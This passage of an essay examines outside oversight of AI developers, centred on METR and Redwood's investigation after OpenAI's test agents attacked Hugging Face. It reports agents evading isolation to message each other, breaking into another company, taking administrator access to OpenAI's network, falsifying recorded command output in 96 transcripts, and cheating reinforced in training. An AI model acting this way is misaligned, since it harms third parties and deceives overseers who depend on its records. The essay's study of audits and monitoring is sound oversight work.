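Researchers have gone further than the governments. Three days before that date, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) set out ways to turn shared safety goals into claims that the other country could check, in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. They treat oversight, proofs and built-in infrastructure as complementary methods. They also say that some mechanisms are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing.

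Political obstacles may matter more for now. Trump has said the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested that September's modest results might be close to the most that US-China relations could support. The technology analyst Paul Triolo thought even the incident channel would last only if it protected sensitive information. Privacy-enhancing technologies might therefore help protect incident reports long before the two governments consider a limit on training.

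### Answers to the four questions

No state has yet put a secret at risk under such an agreement. In theory, the proposals would hide models, data and code from the rival government. They would do less to hide the number and location of chips, and inspectors' visits would expose more.

The result would show whether each state had complied, which could also reveal how far behind it was. Repeated answers could reveal the size of a training run almost exactly. Coarse, infrequent reports would reveal less but make violations harder to catch in time.

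Each state would have to trust the chips or monitoring devices, the people who checked them, and the cluster that analysed the evidence. It would also have to trust that the other state had declared all its computing, and evidence of this would have to come mostly from supply records, informants, and spies.

The current talks are going ahead without this technology, but they don't limit anyone's computing. A verified limit would probably need it, because neither government is likely to open its data centres completely to the other. No state has accepted such a limit, and none has publicly refused one solely because it lacked a way to protect its secrets, so whether the technology would be enough is unknown.

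## The outside investigation of OpenAI's agents

A company can choose to admit outside investigators, even if governments never let a rival's inspectors into their data centres. In July 2026 OpenAI invited three researchers to its offices to study how its AI agents had attacked another company. They read material that OpenAI normally keeps secret, without using enclaves or cryptographic proofs. Their inquiry helps test whether confidentiality is what prevents outside oversight of AI developers, because OpenAI kept some limits in place even after showing them this material.

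OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that work on a task by themselves. OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to learn how OpenAI would score the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company had missed several warning signs.

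### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, investigated OpenAI's agents with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. OpenAI (2026) announced the arrangement on 29 July and left the two organisations to publish the terms. They did so on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI published its own account the same day.

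The three had agreed to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI invited them back twice.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Share of the agents' activity covered |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | about 80, later 285 | unknown |
| 5–6 August | 285 | about 30% |
| 15–16 August | about 1,300 | just over 90% |

Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and its raw chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long. The investigators also received a copy of the agents' main message board and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

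The team checked whether OpenAI had given them everything by comparing the message board with the transcripts. During the second visit, they took a random sample of messages and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the team could trace only three of these to an agent. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, found that most of the activity was missing, and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the team already had. OpenAI chose these transcripts with a simple search similar to one the team had proposed.

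The team then sampled another 100 messages and linked 99 of them to agents in the new collection. If the agents in that collection had written only 95% of the messages, the chance of linking at least 99 would have been about 4%. This check verified the inputs without cryptography, much like the comparison that revealed that Americans were missing from Facebook's data.

Both sets of records came from OpenAI, which weakened the check. The agents had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's network by 19 July, a day before the company copied the message board, so they could have altered the board first. METR considers this unlikely but couldn't rule it out.

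On the third visit, the team also discovered that agents had falsified the recorded output of their own commands in at least 96 transcripts. All the cases it found were small experiments and easy to spot, but the team had missed them earlier, and a report based on the original two-day visit would have left them out.

### What the agreement left out

The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had encouraged the attack. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The period examined ran from 26 June to 13 July, although Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives only the final week, from which nearly all the data came.

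The investigators could not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training or how to correct it, whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. Their scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation. It also excluded earlier message boards that agents had used during training since May, and the agents' continued attack on OpenAI's own network after 13 July.

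METR had wanted a broader inquiry. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had shortly before called on companies to investigate the most serious incidents and find out how training and deployment had produced the agents' motives. METR preferred that independent researchers do this work or at least review it.

OpenAI answered part of the excluded question itself. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training then reinforced this behaviour. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common during the run. OpenAI believes the messaging began when agents trained to work in teams carried the habit over to tasks they were supposed to do alone.

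This explanation is plausible, and somewhat more credible because it reflects poorly on OpenAI. But the investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and the agreement didn't let them check its claims. So the public has an independent account of what the agents did over a few days, but only OpenAI's own explanation of why it had built agents that behaved this way.

Secrecy can explain part of this arrangement, since a graph of how often agents cheated reveals much less about a company's methods than the training records behind it. But secrecy can't easily explain why the investigators couldn't assess how well OpenAI had responded to its own alarms, because OpenAI published many of the relevant facts on the day the investigators' report came out. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to agents using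 an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

### What OpenAI kept out of print

OpenAI agreed from the start that METR and Redwood could describe the general scope and terms of the inquiry, but it could remove any other information that wasn't already public. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published version, citing intellectual property. It gave the same reason for removing the size of the agents' computing budgets, details of how their machines restarted, and some facts about how it had trained and used the main model.

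The team paraphrased the excerpts it couldn't quote and put the paraphrases in curly brackets, so readers can tell which words are the agents' own. It also agreed on a statement at the front of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers therefore learn one fact about the hidden material without seeing it. A zero-knowledge proof aims to provide the same thing, but here readers have to trust METR instead of a mathematical proof.

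It is hard to see how a competitor could have used the other 70 or so excerpts. OpenAI quoted more than a dozen pieces of its agents' reasoning in its publication that day. Some of the excerpts may have mentioned sensitive parts of its systems, but OpenAI could have objected to those without limiting the number.

The investigators also had no access to the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that even its own researchers couldn't use it. Commenters on LessWrong's page for *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* disagreed about the reason. One suspected that OpenAI was protecting research secrets. Restricting access to a model that has just broken into another company also seems an obvious safety measure. Either way, nobody outside OpenAI could test whether the model would behave the same way with different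 instructions.

### What a privacy technology could have changed

Few of these limits would have disappeared if the investigators had used the tools described in earlier sections.

| Limit on the inquiry | Would a privacy technology have helped? |
|---|---|
| Only 30 verbatim excerpts | No, because publishing the words discloses them |
| Missing figures | Partly, since OpenAI could have proved that they fell within a range |
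| No access to the main model | Yes, but an ordinary interface would also have hidden its weights |
| Records chosen by OpenAI | Partly, if OpenAI had sealed its logs when it made them |
| Six days, fixed dates and seven questions | No |

The fourth row shows the clearest use for cryptography. If OpenAI had published a cryptographic commitment to its logs every hour, it couldn't have deleted or rewritten a transcript later without the investigators noticing. Instead, they had to take the company's word that it hadn't redacted the transcripts, most of which seemed to be missing a little of the agent's activity. But a commitment wouldn't have helped with the 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified the output, because it would have covered the false output along with everything else.

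An enclave could let outside investigators search the transcripts without reading them, by running a program that looked for a certain kind of behaviour and returned only a count. METR's experience suggests that the counts would often have been wrong. The team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to search every transcript for agents that had considered warning a human. The search produced ten hits, of which the team judged only three to six to be real. Another search missed falsified output by the agent that had started the message board. The team found such errors by reading the passages and following them up.

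Even with full access, people could read only a small part of the material. The investigators left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the team asked for a second review, another copy of the model replied that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious, because the other agents had approved what the agent did.

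GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found no sign that the model had lied in its analysis but wasn't confident of catching a lie. Several LessWrong readers asked why the team hadn't used another company's model, and the report doesn't say whether OpenAI would have allowed it.

An enclave would have been most useful for running a rival's model, such as Anthropic's, on the agents' transcripts. OpenAI wouldn't want to send its agents' raw reasoning to Anthropic, and Anthropic wouldn't want to put its weights on OpenAI's machines. Inside an enclave, Anthropic's model could read the transcripts without either company seeing the other's secrets, and the investigators could still read the passages it picked out. If a model with public weights was good enough for the job, running it on a computer without a network connection would be simpler.

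### The argument that secrecy is the obstacle

Ben Bucknall, Robert Trager and Michael Osborne make the general argument in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI systems* (2025). They use "mutual privacy" to mean protecting the evaluator's secrets as well as the developer's. They argue that the usual ways of arranging an evaluation fail to do this, especially for the evaluator, and consider cryptography and secure hardware as possible solutions.

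Developers have good reason to protect weights that cost them a great deal to train. The attack on Hugging Face has strengthened the argument for doing so, because a thief could strip out a model's safeguards and use it for similar attacks. OpenAI announced measures in response, including more isolated test environments and tighter control over access to weights, both of which could make it harder to give outsiders the access they want.

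METR's inquiry can also support the case for privacy-enhancing technologies. OpenAI gave three people access, and METR writes that its work depends on strong relationships with AI companies. A company might never give the same transcripts to a hostile academic, a foreign government's safety institute or a competitor's former employee. If outsiders must earn a developer's trust before they can see its secrets, the developer in effect chooses its own overseers. A technology that protected the secrets from any evaluator would allow someone other than the developer to choose who evaluates it.

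This is probably the best reason to keep developing the tools, though OpenAI's case shows that a company can do without them when it wants to.

### The argument that control is the obstacle

OpenAI's decisions during August suggest that the main constraint was the work of assembling the data, not secrecy. On 3 August the investigators sent a proposal for a wider set of records. OpenAI declined because collecting them would take substantial additional time, and the team agreed to continue with what it had. Eleven days later, after the team had shown how much was missing, OpenAI agreed to provide most of what a revised proposal asked for. No new technology had become available in the meantime, but the team had given OpenAI a reason to assemble the data.

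What OpenAI allowed and refused is also hard to explain as only an effort to protect trade secrets. OpenAI gave the investigators over a thousand unredacted transcripts of an unreleased model's raw reasoning, which is among the more valuable things a developer could show an outsider. Yet the agreement excluded a review of how staff handled a security alert, which would probably contain far fewer secrets that a competitor could use.

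Legal risk could explain that choice. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, and an independent finding that its safeguards were inadequate could be useful to anyone suing or investigating it. A secure enclave wouldn't reduce this risk, because the risk comes from the finding itself. This is only a guess about OpenAI's motives, and part of the exclusion has a more innocent explanation. Three researchers who specialise in the behaviour of AI models had six days for the investigation, and OpenAI had separately hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help check its account of the intrusion.

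Money and future access also give a company influence over outside investigators. METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI also raised the team's usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Without the free access and the higher limit, nobody could have analysed the transcripts in the time available.

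METR's team also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. METR says this affected some judgement calls during drafting and editing, but it stands by its conclusions. One LessWrong reader argued that nobody should call such a report independent, because OpenAI could edit it and could refuse to cooperate next time. That is too dismissive of a report that documents hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacking another company. But Michael Wagner used the phrase "independence by permission" to make the same underlying complaint about Meta's election studies.

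Developers have also been slow to release information that needs no protection. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published its model card, a short document that includes safety information, about three weeks later. Competition to release models quickly can explain this delay, but secrecy can't, because a model card contains only what the company has decided to make public.

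### Locked rooms and resident evaluators

METR's team worked under much older safeguards: supervised premises, admission only for a few people OpenAI had approved, and OpenAI's right to review what they published. These protected OpenAI's secrets well enough for it to invite the team back twice. They also let the investigators change their methods as they learned more, which is harder when both sides must approve each program before an enclave will run it. Human work also took up most of the time in the Gemini pilot's rehearsal, so using an enclave instead of supervised premises wouldn't necessarily have made this inquiry faster.

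The older safeguards protect the company better than they protect the investigators. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt wrote part of their first draft at OpenAI, which then sent it to their outside accounts. They also ran their searches on OpenAI's models. An investigator who wanted to keep a line of inquiry secret from the company would need a different arrangement, so Bucknall and his colleagues have a good point about mutual privacy.

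Letting outside investigators stay longer would solve some problems that giving them a better room to work in would not. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. An evaluator already at OpenAI in May could have asked about the first message boards when a team there noticed one, weeks before the attack. But an embedded evaluator whom the company can send home still depends on its permission, as a visiting one does. The promises will be worth more if someone other than the developer chooses the evaluators, and if the evaluators can publish findings that the company dislikes.

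Researchers have also proposed regular audits with deeper access, including Miles Brundage of AVERI and his colleagues in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). Brundage's group accepts that many details relevant to safety and security are legitimately confidential, and concludes that publishing more information can't replace an audit by experts with deep, secure access. The group's four "AI Assurance Levels" range from audits of a system over a limited period to continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. METR's six days were much closer to the bottom of this scale than the top.

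Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, proposed in July 2026 that outsiders assess training runs, which OpenAI's agreement excluded. Its proposal has three tiers of access and distinguishes concentrated secrets from diffuse ones. How a secret is stored affects which safeguard suits it. A model's weights are files that a program can use without anyone reading them, so an enclave can protect them while an evaluator tests the model. Evidence of how a model learned to cheat may be scattered through training logs, changes to the reward system and conversations among staff. An investigator has to read this material and ask people about it to piece together what happened, and will remember some of what they learn.

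An inquiry into training would probably need both methods. The investigators could read the relevant records in a locked room, then use an enclave to run their own tests on copies of the model saved at different stages of training. The tests would show when the cheating began, and the records might show what had changed around then. OpenAI could keep the weights throughout, but it couldn't prevent the investigators from learning something about its methods.

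### Audits required by law

Lawmakers have begun to decide some of this for the companies. Illinois's SB 315 requires AI developers to undergo audits. In the European Union, a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to have independent outsiders evaluate the models that pose the greatest risks, with exceptions such as when they can't find a qualified evaluator. They also agree to give evaluators adequate access, information and time.

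These measures address the problem of control more directly than any enclave could, because a developer can no longer refuse all outside inspection. But a developer that picks and pays its auditor can choose one that asks easy questions, and people can disagree about what counts as "adequate" access. The EU's experience with social media platforms suggests that a legal right of access can take a long time to produce any data.

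A legal duty to grant access also makes enclaves more useful. A company that fears exposure can refuse a voluntary request, but once access is compulsory it has a strong interest in finding the least revealing way to comply. Regulators then have less reason to accept secrecy as an excuse if a tested alternative exists. Enclaves may therefore spread more quickly because of audit laws than because of their own merits.

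One LessWrong reader suggested that serious AI incidents should be investigated the way the US National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes. The comparison is useful because aircraft makers also have many trade secrets but can't use them to choose which days of a failure investigators may study.

### An experiment that would separate the two explanations

If a developer refused an evaluation because of confidentiality, it should accept once a technology protects its secrets. A developer that mainly wants control will find another objection, or accept the technology but insist on choosing the questions, the dates and what the public hears. A useful way to test which reason applies is to offer strong protection for the secrets while letting someone else decide the scope and the publication of results.

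The Gemini pilot wasn't such a test, because Google had not refused an ordinary evaluation and no score was ever made public.

METR's inquiry was nearly the reverse of it, since the investigators saw the secrets and OpenAI controlled the scope. OpenAI's agreement to this arrangement suggests that it cared more about control than secrecy. One company's behaviour in one emergency is weak evidence, though, and the most important exclusion, how the behaviour arose in training, fits either explanation, because training methods are a trade secret and an account of how they went wrong could also embarrass the company.

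At the next incident, investigators could run a smaller test by asking for two sets of records, one full of trade secrets but unlikely to embarrass anyone, and one with few trade secrets that might show negligence. The developer should hesitate over the first set if it is worried mainly about competitors, or the second if it is worried mainly about blame.

### Answers to the four questions

OpenAI kept the main model and its training records secret from the investigators. It let the investigators read raw reasoning but kept most of that reasoning secret from the public. It did both through ordinary rules about access and publication.

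The published result described how the agents had organised themselves and why they joined the attack, and quoted 30 excerpts from their reasoning. It disclosed little that a competitor could use, but it also gave the public no independent account of how training had produced such agents or how well OpenAI had responded.

OpenAI had to trust the three investigators not to misuse what they read. The investigators had to trust OpenAI to supply genuine records, although they could check much of this themselves, and had to rely on one of OpenAI's models for most of the analysis. The public had to trust the investigators' assurance that the report noted anything important OpenAI had removed.

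The cooperation used no privacy-enhancing technology. Better tools might have made the records easier to authenticate and allowed tests with a rival's model, but a longer inquiry with broader questions would still have required OpenAI's agreement.
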